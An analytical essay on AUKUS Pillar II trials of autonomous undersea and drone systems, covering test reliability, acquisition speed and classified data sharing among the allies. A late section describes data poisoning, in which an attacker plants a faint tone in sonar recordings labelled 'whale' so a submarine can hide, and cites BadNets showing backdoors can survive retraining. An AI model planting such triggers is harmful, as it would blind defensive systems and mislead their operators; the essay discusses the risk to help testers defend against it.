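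In July 2026 Australia and the United States carried out Pillar II work off Hawaii during RIMPAC, the world's largest international maritime exercise. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) mentioned no British participants. In a scenario about protecting seabed infrastructure, a HUGIN Superior, an undersea vehicle that steers itself, and a remotely operated vehicle worked together to navigate and search part of the exercise area. The two countries also linked their underwater communications through a relay called Rock Lobster. Justin Dinale, an Australian specialist in naval robots, said the exercise had revealed opportunities to improve communication with the partners' systems. His remark implies a shortcoming, and most officials disclosed less.

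The most recent exercise took place off San Diego in October 2026. *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (Australian Defence Ministers, 2026), published as the exercise began, reported that engineers had fitted new payloads to the Australian undersea vehicles Ghost Shark and Speartooth and to another uncrewed craft, Bluebottle. Such payloads could deliver supplies, launch drones or lay sea mines. *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (Singsit, 2026) reported that the exercise tested both crewed and autonomous systems.

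Two British companies brought software that directly affects human control. One product coordinates a fleet of undersea vehicles so they can divide tasks with less direction from a command centre, which helps when communications fail. The other predicts how well underwater communications will work in a given place. Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026), which carries a British government text, contains no results for either. A navy could use the second product to plan missions so that operators stay in contact, or rely on the first to make losing contact less of a problem. If vehicles are going to operate alone for longer, testers have to examine what they do when nobody can reach them, and a demonstration in which they complete the task covers only the easier part of that.

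### Robustness tests and demonstrations

In a robustness test, staff make conditions worse until something breaks, and they learn most from the runs that go badly, whereas a demonstration has served its purpose once the system works. The two can look alike to an observer because both may use the same drones over the same field.

Most of these events were demonstrations, judging by their published aims. At Upavon and Capstone 4, the partners wanted to show that they could retrain and exchange models and find targets together. Talisman Sabre added a realistic military task, and the Salisbury Plain experiment focused on sharing data. Only TORVICE was clearly a robustness test. The late 2025 exercise at sea combined demonstration with robustness testing, as perhaps did RIMPAC, where the teams looked for weaknesses in how their systems communicated.

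This sorting modestly favours the critics who think that Pillar II mainly serves speed. It rests on press releases, which rarely mention failure, and a classified report on Upavon could record many errors. The missing error rates are therefore weak evidence that nobody measured them. The stated aims are somewhat more informative, because the partners openly said that they set out to attack their own machines at TORVICE, and so had little reason to keep quiet about similar work at the other trials.

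Demonstrations also have some value for safety. Allies cannot run a common test on a model until they can load it onto each other's aircraft, and a team that can retrain a model in hours can correct a dangerous fault just as quickly. However, it is unclear whether anyone would have time to find the fault first.

### What a few weeks of trials can prove

To be 95% confident that a system works at least 99% of the time, the allies would need 299 independent trials without a failure, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 5%. If one trial fails, they would need 473 in total, with no other failures. By the same arithmetic, a maximum failure rate of one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 trials without a failure.

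To fit 299 trials into a three-week exercise, a team would have to complete more than 14 a day, including weekends, all with one system and one version of its software. The late 2025 exercise had about 30 systems to test.

One of the few mission counts that any partner has published comes from Talisman Sabre 2025, where the allies successfully conducted "more than 17" joint missions with remotely operated undersea vehicles, according to the Royal Navy (2025). People steered those vehicles, so the figure doesn't measure AI performance, but it gives an idea of scale. Seventeen successes in 17 attempts would support a claim of about 84% reliability at 95% confidence. The Royal Navy did not say how many missions failed, so the published count cannot support even that claim.

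The trials also have to be independent. If a drone circles the same OT-90 for ten minutes and recognises it in 300 video frames, that is closer to one trial than to 300, because the light, the background and the vehicle hardly changed. The Upavon release lists five types of ground vehicle, but not how many there were of each. If only one self-propelled gun was hired, a model could have passed every test with it on that airfield by learning its dents and paint, and might still fail to recognise another gun of the same type.

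Retraining a model during a trial makes its reliability even harder to establish. If a team flies 100 successful trials, retrains the model, flies another 100, retrains it again and then flies 99, it has 299 flights without a failure. But only the last 99 used the final model, and 99 clean trials support a claim of about 97% reliability. The earlier flights still provide useful evidence about the engine, the radio and the camera. They may also provide evidence about the model, but only if the engineers can show that the retraining changed little. The partners retrained models during the Upavon and Capstone 4 trials and presented this as an achievement. It was one, but it also meant that the final models had less evidence behind them than the length of the trials suggests.

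The model may not need to be right 99% of the time. If an experienced crew checks every alert, a model that is right 90% of the time could be a real help, and 29 trials without an error are enough to support that figure. An exercise can easily provide that many. The same evidence would be a poor basis for letting the model choose what a munition hits.

Testers also do not have to fly every trial. A computer can quickly run a retrained model through thousands of stored pictures and compare its errors with those of the previous version. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes as they look ahead* (2026) describes a planned AUKUS "test and reference environment" that could help, in which the three countries would simulate real operations. It also promises a common baseline for autonomy. If the partners test every new version on the same demanding set of pictures and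 scenarios before anyone flies it, they will have a shared safety practice of the kind that optimists expect. But the Royal Navy did not say whether a model will have to pass. Testers will also have few stored pictures of a target that appeared last week, and none that show what a drone does when an enemy jams its link.

### The officials' reply, and the data that would test it

Officials would object that nobody uses a system in war based on one exercise. The UK government wrote after Capstone 4 that the technology would go onto national platforms "once proven". Nockels told companies that Pillar II is designed to work through each country's existing defence programmes. On this account, the trials are an early stage, and national testing comes before any armed force relies on the technology. It would then be unfair to demand 299 trials without a failure of research at this stage.

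The reply is reasonable, but the UK government did not specify who would do the proving or what would count as proof. The accounts of the trials also do not describe the national tests that are supposed to follow. AUKUS defence ministers announced in December 2023 that they would integrate RAAIT technologies into national programmes in 2024. Capstone 4, one of the main trials, did not start until February 2024, so its results cannot have informed that timetable. Technology that enters a national programme does not necessarily enter service, however, and testers may still have been free to reject it later.

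Published data could settle much of this, and civilian developers routinely release such figures. In *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026), the company Sherpa.ai compared three detectors for drones: one trained on a single drone's pictures, one trained on pooled pictures from several drones, and one that several drones improved together without pooling their pictures. It scored them by mean average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that are not there. Under the looser of its two standards, a detection counts only if the area shared by the detector's box and the correct box is at least half of the total area they cover. An AUKUS trial could report the same score for each country's drone before and after retraining. It would be better to report the score separately for each type of target, since an average can hide a type that the model nearly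 always gets wrong, and to include the number of false alarms on civilian vehicles.

A serious argument against publishing all this is that an enemy could use it. If an enemy learned that a certain kind of jamming stopped 60% of the robots at Cultana, it would buy more of those jammers. But the governments could withhold the details of the attacks and still disclose how many missions the vehicles attempted, whether an ally must retest a retrained model before loading it, and whether a partner's objection has ever delayed or cancelled a flight.

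Comparing the trials would be the most useful way to judge whether the joint work spread assurance. It did if the partners repeated the TORVICE attacks on the drones at Capstone 4 and the machines at Shoalwater Bay, and the failure rate fell each time. If they attacked only the robots at Cultana and then returned to demonstrating how quickly they could find targets, the work mostly spread the ability to retrain models.

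## Whether AUKUS has sped up the fielding of autonomous systems

By December 2026 it was still hard to point to an autonomous system in service that AUKUS had clearly brought forward. Officials often credit Pillar II with making such systems arrive sooner. Captain Keith Taylor, who is responsible for the British part of Maritime Big Play, said the exercises let the partners "turbo charge the development of robotic and autonomous systems", according to the Royal Navy (2026). But he was describing development, and a system is fielded only when ordinary units have it and may use it on operations. The better evidence of acceleration concerns undersea equipment that has not arrived yet.

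### Where the time could come from

The clearest time saving is in export paperwork. American companies used to need individual licences to send most military technology, including technical drawings and advice, to Britain or Australia. Congress made an exemption possible in December 2023, and it took effect on 1 September 2024, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project*. A British open licence came into force the same day, and Australia amended its own law. A separate American reform had already removed many of the licence requirements for items with both civilian and military uses.

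The American exemption applies only if everyone in a transaction is an authorised user or has registered with the State Department's defence trade office, and if the item is not on a list of excluded technologies. By mid-2026 more than 700 British and Australian organisations had enrolled. The State Department reported that only about 18% of relevant requests in a sample period were ineligible for the exemption because of the list.

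That percentage is weak evidence about undersea weapons. Soon after the signature project was announced, Squire Patton Boggs wrote that the list still covered classified payloads for UUVs and techniques for making the vehicles harder to detect. Both are close to the core of what the project is supposed to develop. The ministers had promised to narrow the list but had not yet published a change. A count of requests also gives a routine spare part the same weight as a torpedo's guidance software, so the excluded 18% could contain much of the work that is slowest to approve.

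Critics who think autonomous systems are being fielded too quickly have little reason to object to AUKUS easing export licensing, because the officials who grant export licences do not check whether the technology works.

The joint innovation challenges, in which companies compete for development money, are small by comparison. Britain named four suppliers that will share £3 million for work on controlling undersea systems and operating them in teams. Australia awarded A$6.2 million to BAE Systems Australia, L3Harris and Mission Systems, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *AUKUS Pillar 2 Challenge winners announced* (2026). The Australian money pays for navigation data and for communication between undersea vehicles and commanders' systems, with demonstrations due by the end of 2026. Fielding better communication sooner could help human control, because an operator cannot stop a vehicle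 that never receives the order. But these sums pay for prototypes, and each navy would still have to decide whether to buy the resulting systems.

Common payload interfaces could save much more. A payload is whatever a vehicle carries for its mission, such as a sonar, a radio relay or a mine. Suppose the three navies have four types of undersea vehicle and want to use six payloads on all of them. Engineers would have to design 24 connections if they handled each one separately. If the navies agreed on one standard for fittings, power and software messages, engineers would only need to adapt each vehicle and each payload once, for a total of ten adaptations.

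The testing does not shrink in the same way, because all 24 combinations still have to be checked. A mine that drops cleanly from a large vehicle may unbalance a small one, and a sonar that works well on a quiet vehicle may pick up little over the motor noise of another. A project manager who has planned for ten engineering jobs may not have left time for these tests. The shared command-and-control software that the Royal Navy listed among the partners' aims for 2026 should also reduce duplicated work, but a fault in it could affect all three fleets.

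Shared procurement would save time if one country could buy through another's existing contract or completed competition. Few public signs of this have appeared so far. Even the signature project will deliver "national systems" from 2027, according to *Five years on*, an article in Shephard by the defence journalist Harry McNeil.

### The signature project

Pete Hegseth, Richard Marles and John Healey, then the defence ministers of the three countries, announced the signature project at the US Embassy in Singapore on 30 May 2026. The partners will develop payloads and "enabling systems" for their UUVs, with deliveries starting in 2027. The Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026) lists purposes including protecting seabed cables and pipelines, surveillance, strikes, logistics, hunting submarines, attacking surface ships, countering mines, electronic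 warfare and operations in disputed coastal waters. Nockels, Australia's Pillar II lead, stressed that the equipment had to work seamlessly with British and American systems, and the Australian Department of Defence (2026) expects the partners to use the payloads on one another's vehicles.

In the Australian Department of Defence's *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026), the ministers talked mostly about speed and money. Marles promised to put the equipment "into the hands of the war fighter" in 2027. Healey conceded that the partners had "talked too much and delivered too little", and committed more than £150 million of British money to sensors and weapons for undersea drones. Marles spoke of "real dollars", but neither he nor Hegseth gave a figure for the project.

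None of the three mentioned AI, testing or human control in those remarks. The Australian Submarine Agency's account of their joint statement does not mention them either, although AI is obviously relevant to surveillance. This is weak evidence about how the partners will test the equipment, since ministers rarely discuss test plans in public remarks. It is better evidence that they expect to be judged by the delivery year.

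It is also unclear how much AI the project involves. A vehicle can carry supplies to a fixed point on the seabed with ordinary navigation software, whereas finding a submarine in a week of sonar recordings is much better suited to machine learning. A strike payload could raise the question of whether a person or software selects the target. A delivery in 2027 might therefore be an early success for Pillar II even if it does not include an autonomous weapon.

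In October 2026 Australia gave the first public details of its own payloads for Ghost Shark, Speartooth and Bluebottle. Australian Defence Magazine's *Government unveils AUKUS Pillar 2 payloads* (2026) gives examples including supply caches, aerial drones and sea mines. Sea mines raise safety concerns even without AI, because they can explode long after anyone last checked what was passing over them.

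It is hard to tell how much of this work AUKUS caused. Marles described the payloads as a critical part of Pillar II, but also as "sovereign developments" that Australia would show its partners. Australian Defence Magazine lists the designers as the Australian navy, two Australian defence agencies and industry. The partners had also been testing payloads together for three years. Australia may therefore have begun some of the equipment arriving in 2027 for itself, with allies helping to test it and ministers later labelling it part of the signature project. Allied testing could still have saved time, but less than the short gap between announcement and delivery suggests.

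### The torpedo fired from Excalibur

On 13 September 2026 the Royal Navy's uncrewed underwater vehicle Excalibur fired an American Mk 48, a heavyweight torpedo that submarines use against ships and other submarines, at a test range in Scotland. *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026) reported that this was an exercise version, and that the engineers wanted to show that the mechanical, electrical and software connections between the torpedo and the vehicle worked. The British government said it was the first time Britain or the United States had launched a heavyweight torpedo from an uncrewed underwater vessel.

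A US Navy office for rapid development approved Project Broadsword in February 2026, according to Rafidiarimanda (2026), in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, a post on the independent newsletter The AUKUS Observer. The firing came about seven months later. The project also required real collaboration, since engineers had to put one country's weapon on another's vehicle. It is probably the best example the partners have made public of AUKUS getting a specific technical job done fast.

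But nobody has fielded the combination. When the Royal Navy (2025) unveiled Excalibur in May 2025, it described the 12-metre vessel as experimental and planned two years of sea trials. The vehicle came out of Project Cetus, a three-year British programme. The next step with torpedoes is an American project, Cutlass, which will use a different vehicle, Anduril's Dive-XL, and study tactics and command and control. Rafidiarimanda gives no date for any navy to have an armed UUV of this kind in service.

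The firing also did not answer the hardest safety questions. A launch can prove that the torpedo leaves the tube, receives its instructions and does not damage the vehicle, but not whether software aboard Excalibur could tell a warship from a ferry, or what the vehicle would do if it lost contact after receiving an order to attack. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, said the test validated the allies' vision of "true interchangeability". It was a good test of that, but Allison's account does not describe how the shot was authorised, which would matter more for human control.

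This sort of speed does not require an alliance either. Rafidiarimanda points out that Ukraine had already used armed uncrewed vessels against the Russian fleet in the Black Sea, including an underwater type called Sub Sea Baby. Being at war gave Ukraine a stronger incentive to field such systems quickly.

### What would have come anyway

The evidence that a large autonomous vehicle has reached an AUKUS navy is strongest for Ghost Shark. Pat Conroy, the Australian minister for defence industry, said in October 2026 that a factory less than a year old was delivering the vehicles to the Australian navy at an increasing rate. Australia is spending A$1.7 billion on the fleet, as part of up to A$5.8 billion for uncrewed undersea warfare over ten years.

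Rafidiarimanda argues that Ghost Shark's trials under the AUKUS banner helped lead Australia to order it. They may have, since a navy that has seen a vehicle work alongside allied equipment has one less reason to hesitate. But proving this would require evidence that Australian officials were undecided before the trials and that the results changed their minds or moved the order forward. The money comes from Australia's own investment plan, and Australian Defence Magazine quotes Conroy calling the vehicle "a flagship Australian success story". Australia would probably have bought Ghost Shark without Pillar II, perhaps somewhat later or with fewer payloads to choose from.

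The Bluebottle, a locally designed surface vessel, is a similar case. Australia is buying 40 more for A$176 million, which will bring the fleet to 55, according to McHerron's *AUKUS Pillar II developments* (2026). The navy has used AUKUS exercises to try new equipment on the vessels, but it already operates them, so the follow-on order can be explained without AUKUS.

Project Scylla, a British effort to launch and recover underwater drones through a submarine's torpedo tubes, is harder to classify. The drones would carry out surveillance and work on the seabed. The navy first tested the system in the water in November 2024 and did so again in May 2025. According to Scott's *UK sets IOC goal for submarine AUV launch and recovery capability*, the Ministry of Defence planned for it to reach initial operating capability, the stage at which the first crews can use it, in the financial year ending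 in spring 2027. Scylla could therefore be in service before the signature project delivers anything.

The Royal Navy (2025) wrote that Scylla "is being delivered through AUKUS Pillar 2". Naval News' *UK Royal Navy Completes 2nd Trial of SSN UUV Launch-and-Recovery Capability Development* calls it "a national programme" that takes place within the context of an AUKUS undersea robotics project. Both descriptions can be accurate, but neither shows whether AUKUS sped up the work. It did if American experience with launching drones from submarines saved the British, say, a year of failed attempts, but not if the British would have done the same work in the same order anyway and only added the AUKUS label.

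The large American drone programmes are easier to judge because they came before any AUKUS version. Replicator began under the Biden administration as a national response to China, and the Trump administration followed it with a memorandum on drones in July 2025 and a plan for faster acquisition that November. The United States Studies Centre thought that an AUKUS version could move quickly, partly because the United States had already acquired the relevant technology. If Pillar II did follow, Australian and British factories could add production capacity, but the American drones did not depend on them.

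The British government's 2025 Spending Review earmarked £4 billion for autonomy, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. The £150 million for the signature project equals about 4% of that. The two figures may cover different years, and the smaller may be part of the larger, but most of Britain's push into autonomy clearly has other sources.

Cooperation can also slow projects down, because three governments have to agree on a requirement, an interface and who pays, and any of them can delay the others. In late 2025 British officials were still waiting for the Americans to accept a shorter list of Pillar II priorities, a wait that a purely national project would have avoided.

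### The UK–US partnership of September 2026

Allies can cooperate without AUKUS, which further complicates the comparison. *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards* (Scher, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the United States and Britain signed a declaration on common data standards for defences against drones. Shared interfaces of that kind are one of the main benefits people expect from Pillar II, but these two members pursued them on their own.

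On 22 September, as Prime Minister Andy Burnham travelled to the UN General Assembly in New York, the British government announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) presented the partnership and the Excalibur firing as examples of the two countries working together on rapidly developing technology.

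The partnership connects the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office with the British Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce. *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that they will work on "trusted and interoperable" systems, partly to protect critical infrastructure, in areas including sea lanes and airspace. The government did not publish a detailed timetable, a budget or a list of projects. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reported the next day that Britain "is building" the partnership, suggesting that it is not yet complete.

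The taskforce that forms the British half of the partnership reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the British armed forces, and its leaders have the authority to act quickly, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. The Chief of the Defence Staff, Sir Richard Knighton, said its purpose was to deploy AI "rapidly and responsibly". The announcement of the American partnership gave little indication of how the taskforce will handle conflicts between speed and responsibility. The UK government gives more detail in its declaration on military AI with Ukraine, where it lists AI assurance among the topics for joint research and promises to combine agility with "proportionate governance".

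Australia is not a member of the UK–US partnership. If the partnership produces a useful system in 2027, that would be evidence that the UK and US could have developed it without AUKUS, even though ministers may well mention the pact at the launch. The system could also help Pillar II if the two countries later share it with Australia.

### Dates and budgets that would settle it

Many commentators think AUKUS has not sped up fielding much. In January 2026 the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, reported a growing view that Pillar II remained a "solution in search of a problem", with an agenda too vast for the quick wins it was meant to produce. The institute did not fully share that view. It saw progress in aligning the three countries' rules on exports, procurement and certification, which could save time later. Its report predated the signature project, which gave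 Pillar II the single focus several critics had wanted.

On 3 December 2026, after both the signature project and the torpedo firing, Bryce Barros's brief for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) still treated delivery as unproven. Barros wants the partners to begin with a shared military problem, ask whether existing equipment or a different way of operating would solve it, and experiment only on whatever remains unsolved. He would judge success by how well a system meets agreed requirements and how long it takes to get from an agreed need to initial fielding.

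This is a much better measure than a count of trials, but the result depends heavily on the start date. Suppose the first payload, one that carries supplies, reaches a navy in mid-2027. That would be about a year after the signature project was announced. It would be nearly three years after September 2024, when AUKUS defence ministers named logistics under threat of attack as one of four shared operational problems, and almost six after September 2021, when the leaders first promised joint work on undersea systems. A minister will naturally prefer the shortest figure, so the partners would need to publish the date on which they agreed each need.

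Barros's other test, performance, protects a navy from fielding a system early and then finding that it does not work. It protects others from harm only if the agreed requirements cover their safety.

Even an accurate start date would not show when a system would have been fielded without AUKUS. The most useful documents for estimating that would be national plans from before the partners joined a project. If an Australian plan from 2022 had expected a certain payload in 2030 and the navy received it in 2027, AUKUS could account for up to three years of the gain, minus any time saved by extra national money or a more willing supplier. If the plan had already expected the payload in 2027, there would be no gain to attribute to AUKUS.

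More detailed budgets would also help show whether AUKUS has sped up fielding. The British government could state how much of its £150 million is new and how much it moved from existing undersea programmes. Australia could identify the share of its A$5.8 billion that goes to payloads it developed with its partners, and the United States could publish any budget line at all for the project. New money for joint work would make acceleration more plausible, while money moved from existing programmes would suggest that the equipment was coming anyway.

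To assess the effect on safety, the partners would also have to break down the time saved by activity. In an invented example, a payload needs 30 months under a national programme: eight for export licences, twelve for engineering and ten for testing. AUKUS reduces the total to 18. If licences now take one month and engineering seven, testing still gets its ten months, and critics of speed have no grounds to object. If licences take six months and engineering eight, only four months remain for testing. The payload would arrive on the same day in either case, so the total time saved would not show whether testing had been cut.

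## How the allies share data, and what that does to testing

Collecting test data at sea takes ships, aircraft and months of work. A navy that uses an ally's recordings could save some of that time and test in more conditions. But the AUKUS governments exchange data under rules meant to protect secrets, and those rules also limit which tests a partner can run and how much it can learn about a model it receives.

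### Who may see what

Each country grades information by how much harm a leak could do. The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) sets three grades for Britain: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. Australia uses the same three and adds others, such as PROTECTED, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Guide to Assessing and Protecting Official Information* (2025).

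Release markings separately determine whether people from other countries may have the information. The strictest American one is NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals". Under *Application of Dissemination Controls*, a policy from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, nobody may pass NOFORN intelligence to a foreign government, even a Five Eyes one, without prior consent from the agency that produced it. "REL TO" permits release to the countries listed after it. DCSA, a Pentagon security agency, gives "REL TO USA, FVEY" as a training example, where FVEY stands for the Five Eyes. DISPLAY ONLY lets allies look at material without keeping a copy. That is enough for a briefing but of little use for machine learning, because engineers cannot build a training set from recordings they may not copy.

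Australia restricts some data as AUSTEO, "Australian Eyes Only", or AGAO, "Australian Government Access Only". AGAO is slightly looser. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy amendment* lets the defence department and the intelligence agencies share AGAO material with Five Eyes staff who are on exchange or long-term postings inside their organisations. A British engineer on exchange in Canberra might therefore work with recordings that colleagues at home cannot have. At SECRET and above, the Information Security Manual's *ISM-0854* lets people open AUSTEO and AGAO data only on systems that the Australian government alone controls. Australian engineers could not put such recordings on a training server run by the US Navy, even if both navies wanted them to.

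Data marked as releasable still has to be transferred. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025) found that the Pentagon was sharing classified information with allies over multiple bilateral networks and had no standard for the electronic tags that tell a shared network which partners may open which file. Officials agreed to write one. Without such tags, people may have to sort a batch of 40,000 sound recordings by hand. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, decisions about releasing the most sensitive technology take even longer because several offices with different powers are involved in them. The Pentagon began reforming that process in November 2025 and had completed 26 of 33 planned steps by May 2026.

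Officials know that secrecy can cause harm. The Australian Department of Defence tells staff to consider whether an operation could fail because someone overclassified information that others needed urgently. Withholding a test recording causes harm more slowly, and the official who restricted it will probably never hear about the fault it would have exposed.

### Reports, recordings, labels and models

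Suppose an American submarine follows a foreign one for a day and records it. The United States could share the resulting information in four forms, and each would help an Australian tester in a different way.

The simplest form of shared data is finished intelligence, such as a report that a submarine of a certain class was heading north on Tuesday. An analyst has already drawn the conclusion and can leave out how the information was obtained. Australian commanders may find the report valuable, but it contains no sound recordings, so nobody can test a sonar model on it.

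The recording itself is raw sensor data, which governments guard more closely. Breaking Defense's *P-8 ‘trilateral algorithm’ to hit field this year* (2024) explains that sonobuoy data is highly sensitive even among the Five Eyes because it reveals what a country can hear, where it has put its buoys and what it is tracking. Many recordings together may reveal things that no single one does, such as the pattern of a navy's patrols. The Cabinet Office similarly says that large collections of OFFICIAL information may need extra protection.

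A recording becomes labelled data when somebody adds the right answer, for example that the foreign submarine is audible from 14:10 to 14:35. Testers need this label most, because without it they cannot tell whether a model's output is correct. The label can be more secret than the recording. For instance, if the American crew could identify the submarine only because of an intercepted message, sharing the label might reveal the interception.

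Finally, the United States could train a model on the recording and share only the model. The Australians could then try it on their own recordings without seeing any American ones. But sharing a model can also reveal secrets. Anyone with a copy can test it on recordings of different submarines to find out which ones it misses. Researchers have also recovered pieces of the training data from some models.

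It is unclear how officials should mark a model trained on data with different restrictions. ODNI requires a document to carry the most protective marking found on any of its portions, but the policy does not mention trained models. If officials applied the same rule to them, one NOFORN recording among 10,000 in the training data would keep the whole model from Britain and Australia.

Developers could avoid this by training a separate export version without the restricted recordings. That version would probably be worse at recognising the submarines about which the United States has its most secret information. American test results for the full version would not apply to the export version, so somebody would have to test it separately and tell the allies that the two differ.

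### From sonobuoy to decision

The submarine-detection software on the P-8A is the clearest public case of the AUKUS partners pooling sensor data and models. Dstl (2023) reported in December that British AI algorithms had processed data on American patrol aircraft for the first time. The Australian navy's AI team also began its AUKUS work by programming an algorithm for sonobuoy signals, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024). The team's director, Commander Leigh Jackson, said the algorithm processes the data when there is too much for a person to handle in real time.

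After the buoys radio sound to the aircraft, sonar processing usually separates it into frequencies, because engines and propellers tend to produce steady tones that stand out from the noise of the waves. The AUKUS models then analyse and classify the sound, and the operators decide how to respond. They might drop more buoys around a suspicious contact or, in a war, attack.

Wing Commander Kate Conroy, who leads work on responsible AI at an Australian air force innovation unit, said in the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) that "AI is a helper, not a decider" and that the operators are always in control. How much the software influences their decisions depends on details the department left out, such as whether operators must examine the sound themselves before accepting an alert and whether they ever check sounds the software dismissed. If the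 software exists because there is too much sound for people to process, they probably cannot check everything it rejects.

The partners shared at least sonobuoy data and the models, which they developed together. Nockels, the Australian Pillar II lead, told companies in the Australian Department of Defence webinar that the algorithms processed large volumes of sensor data from the partners' sonobuoys. Michael Moore, who leads the project for Australia, credited "the best data and expertise from across the AUKUS partnership". It is less clear whether the partners shared labelled recordings, or whether each country trained on its own and contributed the resulting software. In the second case, no country's engineers could have checked all the labels.

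In March 2025, before the Australian flight, the team compared new versions of the algorithms during Black Widow, a US Navy exercise off Hawaii. Submarines, ships and aircraft practised finding and attacking a simulated enemy submarine, according to Halldale's *Navy Conducts Advanced Undersea Warfare Training* (2025). An exercise suits this kind of comparison. If every version receives the same sounds, differences in the results must come from the software. And if a friendly submarine plays the enemy, testers can use its log of where it was to label the data reliably. But it still sounds like a friendly submarine, so the version that does best in the exercise might not be the best at finding a Chinese one.

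The Australian Department of Defence did not report which version won or by how much, and no public account of the project gives an accuracy figure. The department's claim about speed could be true even if the software raised many false alarms, as long as it also raised the correct ones early.

To be useful, a detection rate would have to be reported separately for each country's buoys. Suppose the software detects 90% of submarines with American buoys and 70% with Australian ones, and four-fifths of the test recordings come from American buoys. The overall rate would be 86%, which is 16 points too high for an Australian crew using its own buoys.

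The rollout has also been slower than planned. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office managed AUKUS, expected all three countries to have the software in the field by the end of 2024, according to Breaking Defense. The software first flew on an Australian P-8A in July 2025. In June 2026 Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, said only that Britain planned to fly it "in the future", according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Boeing P-8* (2026). Meanwhile, he said, Britain was getting data, insights and operational lessons from its partners' use of the software. This is modest evidence that sharing can help safety, since a country that adopts the software last can learn from the others' errors, though Pollard did not say whether the lessons included any errors.

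### Better tests from shared data

The simplest benefit of sharing data is that the allies can train their systems on a wider variety of it. After the drone trials at Capstone 4 in 2024, Kimberly Sablon of the Pentagon said the allies were stronger because they no longer trained their systems "based solely on US operational data", according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024). Shared data should help underwater too. Warm, shallow seas are full of snapping shrimp, whose constant crackle may be absent from the North Atlantic recordings used to train a model. Australia can supply recordings of this noise much more cheaply than Britain can make its own.

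But Sablon was talking about training, and more training data can improve a model without showing how good it is. To measure that, the partners have to keep some recordings from the developers. They will always be tempted to use those recordings for training instead, especially when recordings of a particular submarine are scarce.

An ally is well placed to resist that temptation. Suppose Australia keeps 500 labelled recordings that no American developer has heard. The United States sends a model, and Australian testers run it on the recordings and send back a score. The Australian navy made the recordings with its own buoys and crews, so the model gains nothing from having learned the quirks of American equipment. The recordings never leave Australia, so testers could use even AUSTEO material, as long as officials agree to release the score.

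That last permission matters because, from a score of 40% on one type of submarine, the Americans would learn both that their model has a weakness and that Australia has good recordings of that type. The testers might have to report results by broad category or send only a pass or a fail. Even a bare fail would be useful, because the developers would know to look for a problem.

The partners are already building software that could make such exchanges routine. According to Pollard, early versions of an "AUKUS AI Toolbox", which will let the three countries rapidly train, retrain and share models, were tried at the British army's 2026 experiment on Salisbury Plain. The engineers could require every retrained model to pass each partner's hidden tests before the Toolbox shares it, but Pollard's description includes no such requirement.

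### Errors that travel with the data

Sharing can also give all three countries the same weakness. If they train on one pool of recordings and a certain quiet submarine is missing from it, all three fleets may fail to hear that submarine, and an alert from a British aircraft will do little to confirm one from an Australian aircraft. Testing will not reveal the gap if the test recordings come from the same pool. The Lowy Institute observes that sensors follow threat priorities and that algorithms detect some patterns more readily than others. A pool built mostly to find Chinese submarines might contain few recordings of Indonesian fishing boats. The software could then be most error-prone around those boats, whose crews have the least say in how it is tested.

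Wrong labels spread in the same way. If an American analyst labels a research ship as a submarine and the allies adopt the recording, they all train their models on the mistake. If the bad label gets into the test set, they may also count a correct answer as an error. To catch such mistakes, Australian analysts could relabel a random sample of, say, 200 American recordings without seeing the original labels. If the two sets of labels differ on 30 recordings, somebody needs to find out why before training continues. But the markings on the recordings may prevent the Australian analysts from getting access to them.

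An enemy could also insert errors on purpose, which is known as data poisoning. Suppose an intruder adds a faint tone to some submarine recordings and changes their labels to "whale". The model may learn that anything with the tone is a whale. An enemy submarine could then hide by producing the tone. Ordinary test results would look normal because none of the test recordings contains the tone.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this kind of attack on road signs in *BadNets* (2017). Their model classified ordinary signs well but mistook a stop sign with a particular sticker on it for a speed limit sign. Some of the effect remained after they retrained the model on Swedish signs. This is worrying for allies who share models, because an Australian team that retrains a poisoned British model on clean Australian data may not remove the fault.

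Restrictions on training data make all of these problems harder to find. A British team that receives an American model without its training data cannot look up whether the data included snapping shrimp, or who labelled it. The team can only test the model, and the result may mislead. If Britain once contributed recordings to the American pool and now tests the model on those same recordings, the model may do well only because it was trained on them. The allies could find exact duplicates without revealing the sounds by exchanging digital fingerprints of their files.

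In the Australian Institute of International Affairs article on escalation, Gerald Mako raises another problem with uneven sharing. Systems built on different data can behave differently under the same conditions, which Mako expects to complicate joint operations and erode trust. But if a British model reported a submarine where an Australian one reported a trawler, both crews would know from the disagreement that something was wrong. Two models with identical training data would be more likely to make the same mistake, so full sharing is not obviously the safest policy. The allies might do better to share recordings for testing generously and keep some differences in how they train.

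### What the Five Eyes recommend

In April 2024, agencies from all the Five Eyes countries, including the NSA, published joint advice on several of these risks in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. It is for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else, as an ally that receives a model would. The agencies recommend checking cryptographically that nobody has altered the model, limiting who can access its parameters, and attacking it in tests to find weaknesses. They also recommend fully evaluating the accuracy, performance and security of each new version of a model before using it. An armed force that followed this advice would retest a model every time it was retrained.

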